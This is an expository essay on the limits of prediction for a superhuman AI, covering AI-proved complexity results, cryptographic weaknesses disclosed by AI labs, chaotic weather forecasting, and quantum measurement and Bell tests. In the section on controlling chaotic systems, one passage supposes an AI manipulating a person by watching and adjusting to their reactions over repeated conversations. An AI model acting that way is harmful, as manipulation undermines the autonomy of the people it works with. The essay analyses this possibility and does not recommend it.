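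Matrix multiplication is a similar case. Multiplying two n × n matrices, which are square tables of numbers, takes about n³ operations by the school method. Volker Strassen found in 1969 that about n^2.81 are enough. Computer scientists write ω for the smallest exponent that such methods can approach. It is at least 2, since the answer has n² entries, and by 2024 they had shown that it is less than 2.372. According to Aaronson, many of his colleagues were extremely confident that ω is exactly 2. He doubted it, though only because he saw no strong argument either way.

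Fortnow's *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) lists among the results of 6 October a matrix multiplication algorithm with an exponent as close to 2.25 as one likes, which OpenAI had formalized in Lean. Seven weeks later OpenAI proved that no algorithm can have an exponent below 2.25, so ω = 9/4. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows then takes a billion operations instead of a trillion. As with ETH, though, an algorithm with a better exponent may be slower at every size anyone uses.

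Aaronson was more surprised by the lower bound than by the algorithm. He had never expected proving that ω is greater than 2 to be much easier than proving that P is not equal to NP. The two results of 24 November are theorems about how far anyone can get with a certain set of operations, whereas the earlier questions were about how far people could get. The exponent 9/4 applies to any AI, however intelligent, that multiplies matrices by adding and multiplying their entries.

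### VP and VNP

Another lower bound came a day earlier and concerns a quantity called the permanent. In the matrix with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9, there are six ways to choose one number from each row so that no two are in the same column. Multiplying the three numbers in each choice gives 45, 48, 72, 84, 96 and 105. The permanent is the sum of these products, which Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, gives as 450. The more familiar determinant uses the same six products but subtracts three of them (48, 72 and 105), which leaves 0.

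An n × n matrix has n! such products, so a 20 × 20 matrix has more than two quintillion. The determinant has a standard shortcut, because its minus signs let one simplify the matrix without changing the result. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent. In 1979 Leslie Valiant proved that computing the permanent is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a 3-SAT problem. He also conjectured that no algebraic circuit of polynomial size can compute it. An algebraic circuit is a calculation that uses only additions and multiplications. Computer scientists write the conjecture as VP ≠ VNP. VP contains the determinant and everything else that such circuits can compute efficiently, and VNP contains all of VP as well as the permanent.

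Anthropic and OpenAI both proved the conjecture on 23 November 2026, with proofs in Lean. As Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that a circuit for the permanent needs at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations for some c greater than 0. This bound grows faster than any polynomial, because a polynomial such as n⁵ equals 2^(5 log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n. The number needed may be much higher, since the best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations.

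Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, points out that both proofs end with a diagonal argument, the technique that Cantor used for the real numbers and Turing for machines. Researchers had the right conjecture but had looked elsewhere for a proof, and neither proof uses geometric complexity theory, a programme they had built over about 25 years with this question in mind.

### P versus NP

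The proof does not extend to ordinary programs, because these can also work on the individual digits of numbers. Fortnow gives an example of how much this can matter. One can test whether an algebraic circuit always gives 0 by feeding it random numbers, since a formula that isn't zero everywhere is zero at very few places. Random trials do not work for 3-SAT, where a single combination out of 2ⁿ may meet all the conditions.

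NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can quickly check a proposed solution that shows the answer is yes. It contains thousands of practical problems, and if 3-SAT had a polynomial-time algorithm, they all would. Fortnow's example is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a list of 300 names is easy, but nobody knows how to find such a group significantly faster than by trying every possible one. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem in NP can also be solved quickly.

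The P versus NP problem was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow discussed it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). He believes P ≠ NP and that he will not live to see a proof by a person or a machine. A proof would have to show that every fast program fails, including every neural network of a suitable size, and he thinks computer scientists understand far too little about what programs can do. He compared using language models to work on the problem to having cavemen cooperate on a trip to the moon.

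Aaronson disagrees about the timing. After the results of 24 November, he wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. His confidence that P ≠ NP has changed less. It fell from 97 to 95 per cent when the models refuted ETH, and rose to 96 after they proved VP ≠ VNP.

A reader of Fortnow's post objected that AI might soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months, and that nobody could be so sure what that much work would achieve. This seems right. Fortnow's argument shows that the problem is very hard for people with the ideas they now have, but computer scientists also thought, wrongly, that lower bounds on ω were far beyond current methods. They have also been wrong about which statements are true. They were right about VP ≠ VNP, but ETH and the widespread belief that ω = 2 turned out to be false. P ≠ NP remains a conjectured limit, although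 it has better support than ETH had, because refuting it would take a far greater speed-up.

The answer to P versus NP might also matter less in practice than people expect. A proof that P = NP could come with an algorithm too slow for anyone to use, as could a refutation of ETH. A fast algorithm would find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one. A proof that P ≠ NP would show only that every fast program fails on some inputs, so an AI could still solve most of the instances people care about.

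### Security without proof

The encryption that protects most of the world's data relies on problems that are conjectured to be hard. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but nobody has published a way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from a product of more than 600 digits in a reasonable time. RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on this difficulty. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, but cryptographers trust RSA because many talented people have tried for decades to find a fast method and failed.

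*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports that each company found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first, then published the statement without naming the algorithms or revealing their methods. They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use. According to the Financial Times, the findings do not break RSA-2048, the version of RSA with 617-digit products.

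The discovery did not contradict any theorem, because nobody had proved that the affected systems were secure. The long failure to break them was evidence about the people who had tried as well as about the mathematics, and it became weaker evidence of security once a better mathematician began to look. Predicting how long such a system will remain safe therefore requires estimating how good future attackers will be at mathematics as well as how fast their computers will be.

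A proof that P ≠ NP would not be enough to show that a cipher is secure. It would show that some instances of 3-SAT are hard, but a cipher needs instances that are hard for almost every randomly chosen key. The particular problem the cipher uses must also be hard, and factoring is probably not among the hardest problems in NP. The cryptographer Nicky Mouha told Basu and Sabin (2026), in *AI's assault on the impossible*, that if P = NP were proved, almost all cryptography would be breakable in theory, though not necessarily in practice.

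Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027. The newer standards rest on different problems, which nobody has proved to be hard either.

The one-time pad, an old encryption method, needs no such assumption. The sender and receiver share a random key as long as the message and use it only once. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that the encrypted text reveals nothing about the message except its length. An attacker who tried every key, even a superhuman AI, would obtain every possible message of that length, with nothing to indicate which one the sender wrote.

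## Weather forecasting and chaos

Weather forecasters, like an attacker facing a one-time pad, lack information that no computer can supply. They understand the laws that govern the air well but never know its present state exactly. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, small errors in the starting state grow until the forecast is worthless. Anyone can know Rule 30's starting row exactly, so it is hard to predict for a different reason.

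### Lorenz's three equations

In 1963 the MIT meteorologist Edward Lorenz, in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, studied a layer of fluid heated from below and reduced its motion to three equations:

dX/dt = 10(Y − X)

dY/dt = 28X − Y − XZ

dZ/dt = XY − (8/3)Z

X measures how strongly the fluid circulates, Y the temperature difference between rising and sinking currents, and Z how far the temperature departs from an even change with height. The left-hand sides are the rates at which these quantities change. Nothing in the equations is random, yet when Lorenz solved them on a computer, the simulated fluid reversed its circulation at seemingly irregular intervals.

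Lorenz noticed that the height of each peak in Z almost completely determines the height of the next. He simplified this relation to a rule for numbers between 0 and 1. If the number is below ½, double it. If it is above ½, subtract it from 1 and double the result. Two numbers that start 0.001 apart soon have nothing to do with each other:

| Step | First number | Second number | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
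| 0 | 0.123 | 0.124 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.492 | 0.496 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 6 | 0.128 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| 8 | 0.512 | 0.256 | 0.256 |
| 10 | 0.048 | 0.976 | 0.928 |

The difference doubles at every step until it is about as large as it can get. Lorenz cautioned that his conclusions about the three equations themselves rested on a numerical solution rather than a mathematical proof. Warwick Tucker supplied a computer-assisted proof about forty years later.

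In chaotic systems of this kind, a small error grows exponentially on average:

error after time t = starting error × e^(λt)

The number λ is called the Lyapunov exponent, and the error doubles every 0.69/λ units of time. A forecast is useful until its error grows too large, so its range is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings this takes. If errors double every two days, measurements ten times more accurate allow log₂ 10, or about 3.3, extra doublings, which extends the range by between six and seven days. Another tenfold improvement adds the same amount. Extending the range by a hundred days would require measurements about 10¹⁵ times more accurate.

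Lorenz concluded that no method can predict the sufficiently distant future of the atmosphere unless the present conditions are known exactly. His results did not show how distant that was, and he wrote that it could conceivably be a few days or a few centuries.

### Why finer measurements may stop helping

Under the exponential formula, a forecaster can predict as far ahead as she likes if her measurements are accurate enough. In 1969 Lorenz argued that this may be impossible for the atmosphere, because small eddies become unpredictable faster than large ones. The physicist Tim Palmer explains the argument with a simplified example in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (2024).

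A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and ignores any variation inside them. Suppose a model with boxes 10 kilometres wide gives good forecasts for seven days. Halving the width of the boxes removes the error from eddies between 5 and 10 kilometres across, but leaves the error from smaller ones. If errors at this smaller scale grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only half as much time as before, or three and a half days. The next halving adds half of that, and so on:

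7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

However small the boxes, the forecast never reaches beyond 14 days. The ratio of ½ is only an illustration. In the standard theory of turbulence, an eddy half as wide takes about 0.63 times as long to turn over, and the series 1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + … still has a finite sum, about 2.7. If eddies of all sizes took equally long to turn over, each halving would add the same amount of time, and there would be no limit on how far ahead forecasts could reach. In Lorenz's 1969 model, the motions of single clouds were predictable for about an hour, those of ordinary weather systems for a few days, and those of the largest patterns for a few weeks.

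Lorenz asked in the title of a 1972 talk whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. People usually use "butterfly effect" to mean the exponential growth in his 1963 equations, but Palmer points out that the talk was about the stricter limit.

Nobody had proved this limit when Palmer wrote. He explained that it was unknown whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, have this property, and that the question is related to one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems. In real air, viscosity smooths out eddies smaller than about a millimetre, so the series does not continue forever. Below that size, errors grow exponentially and double in a fraction of a second, so halving them would extend the forecast by only that fraction of a second. The two-week limit is therefore a conjectured physical limit, supported by theory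 and simulations.

### Estimates of the limit

The two-week figure goes back to 1966, when Jule Charney and colleagues found that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. In *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model* (1982), Lorenz judged that ten-day forecasts could become as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time. This has roughly happened. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Zhang, Sun and colleagues put the range of useful forecasts at about ten days, up from seven days thirty years earlier.

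To find out how much further ahead forecasts could reach, Zhang and colleagues treated a leading weather model as the real atmosphere. They ran it for 20 days from six dates, ten times from each, with slightly different starting conditions. When these differences were as large as today's measurement uncertainties, it took 10 to 12 days for the runs to become as unlike one another as randomly chosen weather. With differences a tenth as large, it took 14 to 15 days. In one case, a run with a minutely altered starting state predicted that 15 days later northern Europe would be slightly mild and most of the United States extremely cold. Northern Europe actually had a cold surge, and most of the United States had near-normal temperatures. The run from the unaltered state also missed the cold surge, and its pressure patterns differed from those of the altered run about as much as from the real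 ones.

The growth of error closely followed this equation, in which ε is the error as a fraction of its maximum:

dε/dt = (aε + b)(1 − ε)

The term aε gives the exponential growth of errors in large weather systems. The term b stands for errors that spread upwards from small scales such as thunderstorms. Because b does not depend on ε, the error starts to grow at once even if ε is zero. With the fitted values of a and b, cutting the starting error to one part in ten billion extended the forecast by perhaps only hours or minutes more than the tenfold improvement did.

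The limit also depends on the size of the weather feature. Zhang and colleagues estimated it at less than three days for features under 200 kilometres across, less than five for those under 400, and less than ten for those under 1,000. A second model with grid boxes 3 kilometres wide gave similar results, but the team could run only one pair of ten-day simulations with it. Estimates from other simulations are about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. All these estimates depend on the assumption that the models represent the growth of small errors correctly.

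Forecasters are still some way from the two-week limit. According to Zhang and colleagues, reducing today's starting errors by a fifth could extend forecasts by a day, and halving them could extend forecasts by two. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that errors in the large-scale pattern may often harm regional forecasts more than errors spreading up from the smallest scales. A superhuman AI could therefore improve forecasts by extracting more from satellite data, choosing where to place instruments and building better models. If the two-week limit is real, these improvements would extend forecasts by only a few days.

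### Machine-learning forecasts

A conventional weather model calculates the motion of the air from physical laws. A machine-learning model learns from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. *GraphCast* (2022) introduced a Google DeepMind model that makes a ten-day global forecast in under a minute. The model was more accurate on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures than the best conventional systems that produce a single forecast. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs the leading conventional model, has also issued forecasts from its own AI model since February 2025.

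These models became accurate without reproducing the butterfly effect. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig divided the usual starting uncertainty by 1,000 and started a conventional model and Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei, from the resulting states. The small differences grew very quickly in the conventional model but hardly at all in Pangu-Weather, whose forecasts therefore made the atmosphere look predictable without limit. Palmer attributes this to the training data, in which the smallest scales are already about as uncertain as they can be, so the model is never trained on examples of tiny errors growing.

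The problem persists in more advanced models. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), retested Pangu-Weather along with five other AI models, including GraphCast and a hybrid that calculates large-scale motion from physical laws. Some showed no rapid growth of small errors. Others did, but the growth came from numerical noise, and in some cases it disappeared when the same model ran on a different type of processor. This makes little difference to forecasts at present, because the butterfly effect becomes the main source of error only when starting errors fall to about a tenth of their current size. But it makes an AI model's behaviour poor evidence about how far ahead anyone could predict the real atmosphere.

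### Can better starting conditions beat two weeks?

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the two-week limit by comparing GraphCast with real weather. They took 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, and searched for the starting conditions that would have produced the best forecast:

1. Run GraphCast for two days from the standard record of the atmosphere at the starting time.
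2. Compare the forecast with what the record shows actually happened. Calculate how a small change in each starting value would affect the error, and adjust all the values slightly to reduce it.
3. Repeat this many times, then extend the forecast by three days and continue, up to 14 days. For 61 of the starting times, use more precise arithmetic and continue to 32 days.

The adjustments were about as large as the normal uncertainty in such records. They reduced the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average and by at least 77 per cent in every case. The 61 longer runs stayed useful for 27.5 days by the usual standard, and their match with the real weather remained statistically significant until day 33.

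If errors from small scales ruin every forecast after two weeks, no starting conditions should produce a good forecast for a month. Vonich and Hakim therefore suggested that small-scale errors may affect large-scale weather only weakly. They also found that the improvement did not come from blurring the forecasts, which can reduce the measured error without adding information. On average, the adjustments strengthened the tropical circulation, which balloon measurements suggest the standard record underestimates. The adjustments did not look like the meaningless patterns that researchers use to trick image classifiers.

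But the method needs the later weather to find the starting conditions, so it cannot make a real forecast. The adjustments might also compensate for GraphCast's mistakes instead of correcting errors in the original starting conditions. This is easier in a chaotic model, because small changes at the start can greatly change the later forecast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted conditions to Pangu-Weather, the error after four days fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, which may explain some of the difference.

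In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (November 2026), Vonich and Hakim left the starting conditions unchanged for 36 dates in 2017 and adjusted the weather model GraphCast to fit each period of weather. This reduced the error over ten days by 76 per cent, almost as much as the 79 per cent they obtained by adjusting the starting conditions. A good fit therefore cannot show whether the starting conditions or the model was wrong.

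They then accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. For the height of a pressure level that forecasters use to track large weather systems, the changes now reduced GraphCast's error by 31 per cent instead of 79, while Pangu-Weather's improvement rose from 14 to 21 per cent. Changes that help both models may correct real errors in the starting conditions, but they could also compensate for faults the models share. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that their 30-day result shows a longer limit. Their work still gives some reason to think that better estimates of the present weather would improve forecasts, but it is weak evidence against the two-week limit.

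### Chaos as a ceiling on intelligence

In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in it, and could see the future as clearly as the past. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that chaos rules out such an intelligence, even with unlimited computing power, if it has to obey the laws of physics. It can never measure anything perfectly, and better reasoning cannot recover the missing information. To predict a chaotic system further ahead, it would have to multiply the precision of its measurements for each additional stretch of time.

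Heninger's example is a pinball bouncing between round posts. Each bounce off a curved surface multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's position by about five. Suppose a player knows the starting position to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres. After 12 bounces the uncertainty has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 centimetres. That is roughly the width of a post, so nobody can predict which post the ball will hit next. Measuring the starting position a million times more finely would extend the prediction by fewer than nine bounces, and quantum uncertainty limits how fine the measurement can be.

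Heninger and Johnson also apply the argument to brains. Single neurons and small networks of neurons sometimes behave chaotically. No one knows whether a whole brain amplifies atomic uncertainty into differences in behaviour, but they think such amplification probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. If so, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people. They add that chaos could make it far harder, or even impossible, to emulate a brain on an ordinary computer, because a simplified model of a chaotic neuron might leave out details that matter.

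The pinball calculation gives a valid limit on prediction. How much this limits what an AI could achieve depends on whether the task requires exact prediction.

### Predicting averages

Many tasks require only averages or probabilities. In the table of doubling numbers, knowing the starting value to three decimal places isn't enough to predict the twentieth number. But for almost every starting value, about a tenth of the numbers in a long sequence will fall between 0.2 and 0.3.

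Lorenz (1975) made a similar distinction for climate, between predicting the order in which future states of the atmosphere will occur and predicting how its averages will respond to a change in outside conditions, such as stronger sunlight. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Chicago on a particular day next July, but July will be warmer than January because the city receives more sunlight then. Climate scientists can likewise estimate the effect of carbon dioxide on average temperatures decades ahead. Their main difficulties are representing clouds and other small-scale processes and predicting how much carbon dioxide people will emit.

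Forecasters also use probabilities for the next few days. They run a model about 50 times from slightly different starting conditions and count how many runs produce rain. The runs stay similar for longer on some days than on others, so forecasters can judge how far to trust them. According to Palmer, relief agencies now send supplies before a disaster if its forecast probability is high enough. A superhuman AI could make these probabilities more accurate even where it could not determine what would happen.

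Averages can be unpredictable too. Heninger and Johnson point out that some chaotic systems can settle into one of several long-term patterns depending on how they start, and that in others the averages change unpredictably.

Brain emulation, however, may not require exact prediction. If random molecular motion makes a brain's behaviour unpredictable, two perfect copies of that brain would also soon behave differently. An emulation need only behave as the original might have. Chaos would prevent this only if realistic behaviour depended on details too fine to simulate, which Heninger and Johnson consider possible but do not show. Even if brains are hard to emulate, that does not show that artificial general intelligence is hard to build, because engineers can build it without copying a brain.

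### Controlling a chaotic system

A good pinball player catches the ball on a flipper, which removes the uncertainty that has built up, and then aims again, so she does not need to predict 12 bounces. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, well-timed pushes can hold many chaotic systems in a regular pattern.

Lorenz's doubling rule shows why this works. The number ⅔ stays at ⅔ forever, but any number near it moves twice as far away at each step. Suppose a controller can measure the number to within 0.001 and, before each step, pushes it to what looks like ⅔. Each push leaves the true value within 0.001 of ⅔, and the next step leaves it within 0.002. Allowing for the error in the new measurement, no later push needs to exceed 0.003. The controller can keep the number near ⅔ indefinitely, although with the same measurements she could not predict it ten steps ahead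 if she left it alone.

Chaos also lets small pushes have large effects. Under the doubling rule, a push of less than 0.001 can produce any chosen value ten steps later. NASA used this kind of sensitivity in the 1980s, when small manoeuvres changed how the spacecraft ISEE-3 swung past the Moon and eventually sent it to a comet. But choosing a single push correctly takes as much precision as a forecast. To land within 0.01 of the target after ten steps, one must know the present value to within about 0.00001. Someone who can measure and correct along the way needs far less precision.

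Steering the weather would be much harder than steering a spacecraft. A controller would have to measure and push the air in many places at once, and any disturbance she missed would grow as fast as the effects of her pushes. An AI might find a small intervention that shifted a storm a few days later, within the range of a good forecast. One push could not set the weather for a particular day next year, but repeated corrections might in principle control the weather further ahead than any forecast could predict it.

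The same consideration weakens the argument about manipulation. A salesman cannot predict a whole conversation, but he can watch the customer's face and change his approach. An AI that talked to someone regularly could also adjust to their reactions, so it would need only rough predictions of the next few responses. Chaos in the brain would be a greater obstacle if the AI had to send a single message without seeing how the person reacted.

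## Quantum measurement

Chaos makes small measurement errors grow. In Laplace's physics, better instruments could always make the starting errors smaller, but quantum mechanics, the theory of matter and light at the scale of atoms, limits how small they can be. It also gives only probabilities for the results of many measurements, even to someone with the most complete description of the object that the theory allows.

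### The uncertainty relation

In 1927 Earle Kennard proved that no particle can be in a state in which both its position x and its momentum p (mass times velocity) are sharply defined:

σ(x) × σ(p) ≥ ħ/2

Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. To find the two spreads, a physicist prepares many electrons in the same way, then measures the position of some and the momentum of others. In 1929, Howard Robertson extended the relation to any two quantities A and B. The right-hand side becomes half the magnitude of the average of AB − BA, where A and B are the operations that represent the quantities. It is zero if the order of the operations makes no difference.

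If an electron's position has a spread of a tenth of a nanometre, about the width of an atom, its momentum must have a spread of at least 5.3 × 10⁻²⁵ kilogram-metres per second. Dividing by the electron's mass, 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ kilograms, gives a velocity spread of at least about 580 kilometres per second. For an 80-gram pinball located just as precisely, the minimum velocity spread is less than 10⁻²³ metres per second, far too small to notice.

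The relation limits the states particles can be in, not the quality of instruments. Busch, Lahti and Werner (2013) point out in *Proof of Heisenberg's error-disturbance relation* that no particle in this pair of experiments undergoes both measurements. Perfect instruments would therefore record the same spreads.

One can still learn both the position and the momentum an electron had at a past time. If two detectors register the electron one after the other, its velocity between them can be calculated from the distance and time between the detections. Werner Heisenberg conceded this, but the information is useless for prediction because the second detector changes the electron's momentum.

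### How measurement disturbs a particle

Heisenberg's 1927 paper discussed a different limit. Locating an electron precisely under a microscope requires light of short wavelength, and a photon of such light strongly disturbs the electron's momentum. Heisenberg argued that the error in the position multiplied by the disturbance to the momentum must be at least roughly Planck's constant. He never defined the two quantities precisely, and physicists still disagree about how to define them.

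Ozawa, in *Universally valid reformulation of the Heisenberg uncertainty principle on noise and disturbance*, defined them for a particle in a given state. The error ε is the typical difference between the instrument's reading and the position before the measurement. The disturbance η is the typical change in momentum. He showed that their product can be as low as zero, and proved a longer relation in place of Heisenberg's:

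ε(x)η(p) + ε(x)σ(p) + σ(x)η(p) ≥ ħ/2

If a position measurement has zero error, it must disturb the momentum by at least ħ/2 divided by the original spread in position. An exact measurement can therefore disturb the momentum very little only if the position was very uncertain beforehand.

Busch, Lahti and Werner objected that one cannot generally compare a single particle's momentum before and after a measurement, because no experiment reveals both values. They instead compared the results of many measurements and defined error and disturbance as worst-case properties of the instrument. With these definitions, they proved that the product of error and disturbance is at least ħ/2 whenever both are finite.

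In *Disproving Heisenberg's error-disturbance relation*, Ozawa (2013) replied that the two momenta can be compared in his examples. He added that the new relation does not constrain his error-free instruments, since their worst-case disturbance is infinite and zero times infinity has no definite value. But the two sides had mostly proved different statements. Busch and colleagues had already said that an error-free instrument must have an infinite worst-case disturbance, and that their result did not contradict his.

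Experiments cannot settle which definition is better. *Tight qubit uncertainty relations studied through weak values in neutron interferometry* (2025) found that neutrons obey Ozawa's relation closely, as quantum theory predicts, but Busch and colleagues accept the same predictions. In September 2026, *Proof of Heisenberg's Error-Disturbance Relation for Individual Measurements* proposed a third definition, in which the error is the uncertainty in position that remains just after the measurement. Whichever definition is used, no instrument can measure every electron's position exactly and leave its momentum unchanged.

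### Bell's theorem

Each electron might still have an exact position and momentum that quantum theory leaves out. Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued in 1935 that the theory was incomplete. If they were right, quantum randomness might be like the randomness of a coin toss, and a superhuman AI might learn to predict what people cannot. In 1964 John Bell found a way to test a large class of theories that would supply the missing details.

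The simplest version, from 1969, is called CHSH after John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt. Two experimenters, Alice and Bob, are far apart, and each receives one particle of a pair. Each chooses setting 0 or 1 at random, makes a measurement and records +1 or −1. After many rounds they multiply their results for each round and work out the average product E for each combination of settings. They then calculate:

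S = E(0,0) + E(0,1) + E(1,0) − E(1,1)

Suppose each particle carries instructions that fix its result for either setting. Call Alice's two possible results a₀ and a₁, and Bob's b₀ and b₁. Each pair of particles contributes

a₀(b₀ + b₁) + a₁(b₀ − b₁)

Bob's two numbers are either equal or opposite, so one bracket is 0 and the other is 2 or −2. The total is always 2 or −2, so the average cannot exceed 2. This argument assumes locality (neither result depends on the other experimenter's setting) and free choice (the settings are not correlated with the instructions). Adding local randomness to the instructions does not raise the limit.

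In quantum theory, two particles can be entangled, meaning that the pair has a definite state but neither particle has one of its own. With suitable measurements on such pairs, three of the averages are about 0.71 and the last is about −0.71. S is then 2√2, or about 2.83, the most that quantum theory allows.

One can also describe the experiment as a game. Alice and Bob win a round if their results match, except when both settings are 1, in which case the results must differ. With instructions they can win at most 75 per cent of the time on average, but with entangled particles they can win about 85 per cent. They cannot use the entangled particles to send messages, because each person's results look like fair coin tosses until the two compare them.

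### Loophole-free tests

Alain Aspect and colleagues measured S = 2.697 ± 0.015 in 1981, but their experiment left loopholes. The detectors missed many photons, and the ones they detected might not have been typical. The measurement settings also stayed the same long enough that a signal could have passed from one side to the other. A later version changed the settings quickly but in a regular pattern.

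Hensen, Bernien and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins*, closed both the detection loophole and the locality loophole. They used electrons in two diamonds 1,280 metres apart in Delft, and chose each setting and finished each measurement within the 4.27 microseconds that light takes to cover that distance. Each electron had emitted a photon towards a station between the laboratories. Detecting a suitable pair of photons there showed that the electrons were entangled, and the team counted every trial with such a detection.

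Signals came only a few times an hour, so 220 hours of measurement produced 245 trials. The result was S = 2.42 ± 0.20. If a local theory were true, the probability of a violation at least that large would be at most 3.9 per cent. By the standards of physics, this is fairly weak evidence against local theories.

Two experiments with photons soon gave much stronger evidence. *Three ways to find comfort with the Bell proof and the results* (Gill, Helland and Jongejan, 2026) gives the corresponding probabilities as 3.74 × 10⁻³¹ for a test in Vienna and 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ for one in Boulder, Colorado. A team in Munich used atoms and reported 2.57 × 10⁻⁹ in 2017, but Gill recalculated the figure as about 7 per cent. Physicists have since carried out a loophole-free test with superconducting circuits (*Possible Vulnerability of Bell-Clauser-Horne-Shimony-Holt Tests used for Quantum Certification*, 2026).

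*Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (Del Santo and Gisin, 2026) describes an experiment with photons 18 kilometres apart, which showed that any hidden signals between them would have to travel at least about 10,000 times as fast as light. It also explains a theorem about experiments with three or more particles. If hidden signals travelled at any finite speed, either people could use them to send messages faster than light or some quantum predictions would be false. Nobody has yet carried out the experiment that the theorem suggests.

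### Why extra information would not help

Bell's theorem rules out local instructions, but other information might still improve predictions of measurement outcomes. Colbeck and Renner (2012), in *The completeness of quantum theory for predicting measurement outcomes*, imagine adding a parameter to the quantum description of a particle. Suppose it tagged half the particles as giving +1 three times in four and the other half as giving +1 one time in four. An observer who couldn't read the tags would see equal numbers of +1s and −1s, as quantum theory predicts, but reading them would let the observer guess right 75 per cent of the time.

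Roger Colbeck and Renato Renner had already published a theorem that excludes this. Colbeck and Renner (2010), in *No extension of quantum theory can have improved predictive power*, proved that no additional information improves predictions for a system whose quantum state is as fully specified as the theory allows. They assumed that:

- measurement results follow the statistics of quantum theory;
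- quantum theory's ordinary equations, which contain no randomness, also describe the interaction between a particle and a measuring device, at least briefly and on a small scale;
- experimenters can choose settings that have no correlation with anything except what lies in the future of the choice, meaning anything that a signal from it at the speed of light or slower could reach.

The additional information must also be available at any time and must not change with when or where someone reads it.

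In the proof, Alice and Bob each have N settings, arranged in a chain that alternates between hers and his. Neighbouring settings are so similar that their results nearly always agree, but the results at the two ends of the chain nearly always differ. Suppose a tag shows that Alice's result at the first setting has a 60 per cent chance of being +1. Bob's result at the neighbouring setting must then have nearly the same chance, and so must Alice's at the next, and so on, which makes the chance at the far end close to 60 per cent. But because the end results differ, that chance must also be close to 40 per cent. Both requirements can be met only if the chance at the first setting is near 50 per cent.

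This reasoning depends on the free-choice assumption, which implies that the odds on one side do not depend on the setting chosen on the other, even for someone who has read the tag. In quantum theory, the probabilities of exceptions along the chain add up to 2N × sin²(π/4N), where N is the number of settings on each side. With 100 settings each, the total is about 0.012, so the tag can shift the odds from 50 per cent by no more than about 0.6 percentage points on average. As N increases, the possible shift approaches zero. Colbeck and Renner then extended the result from entangled pairs to other systems.

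Critics have focused on the free-choice assumption. Del Santo and Gisin argue that it is stronger than the version Bell's theorem needs, and that it excludes some hidden-variable theories in which experimenters choose freely in the ordinary sense and cannot send messages faster than light. Defenders reply that a choice should be correlated only with what it could have caused. *Observability and Predictability in Quantum and Post-Quantum Physics* (2024) objects instead that the theorem does not clearly separate variables that nobody can access from information that would help someone make predictions, and argues that a real gain in prediction would require standard quantum predictions to fail somewhere.

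The theorem is mathematical, but its assumptions are claims about nature, so the resulting limit on prediction is physical. If the assumptions are true, even a superhuman AI with perfect instruments and a quantum computer could not predict these results better than a physicist who knows the quantum state. Two people who measure entangled particles can use this limit to produce a secret key that no eavesdropper can guess, however intelligent.

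### Theories in which nothing is random

Some physicists avoid these conclusions by rejecting an assumption of the theorems. In Bohmian mechanics, which Louis de Broglie proposed in the 1920s and David Bohm developed in 1952, every particle always has an exact position. A wave guides the particles, and their starting positions determine all results. The theory is not local, because Alice's setting can instantly affect the motion of Bob's particle. Bell's theorem therefore does not rule it out, and Colbeck and Renner say it must violate their free-choice assumption.

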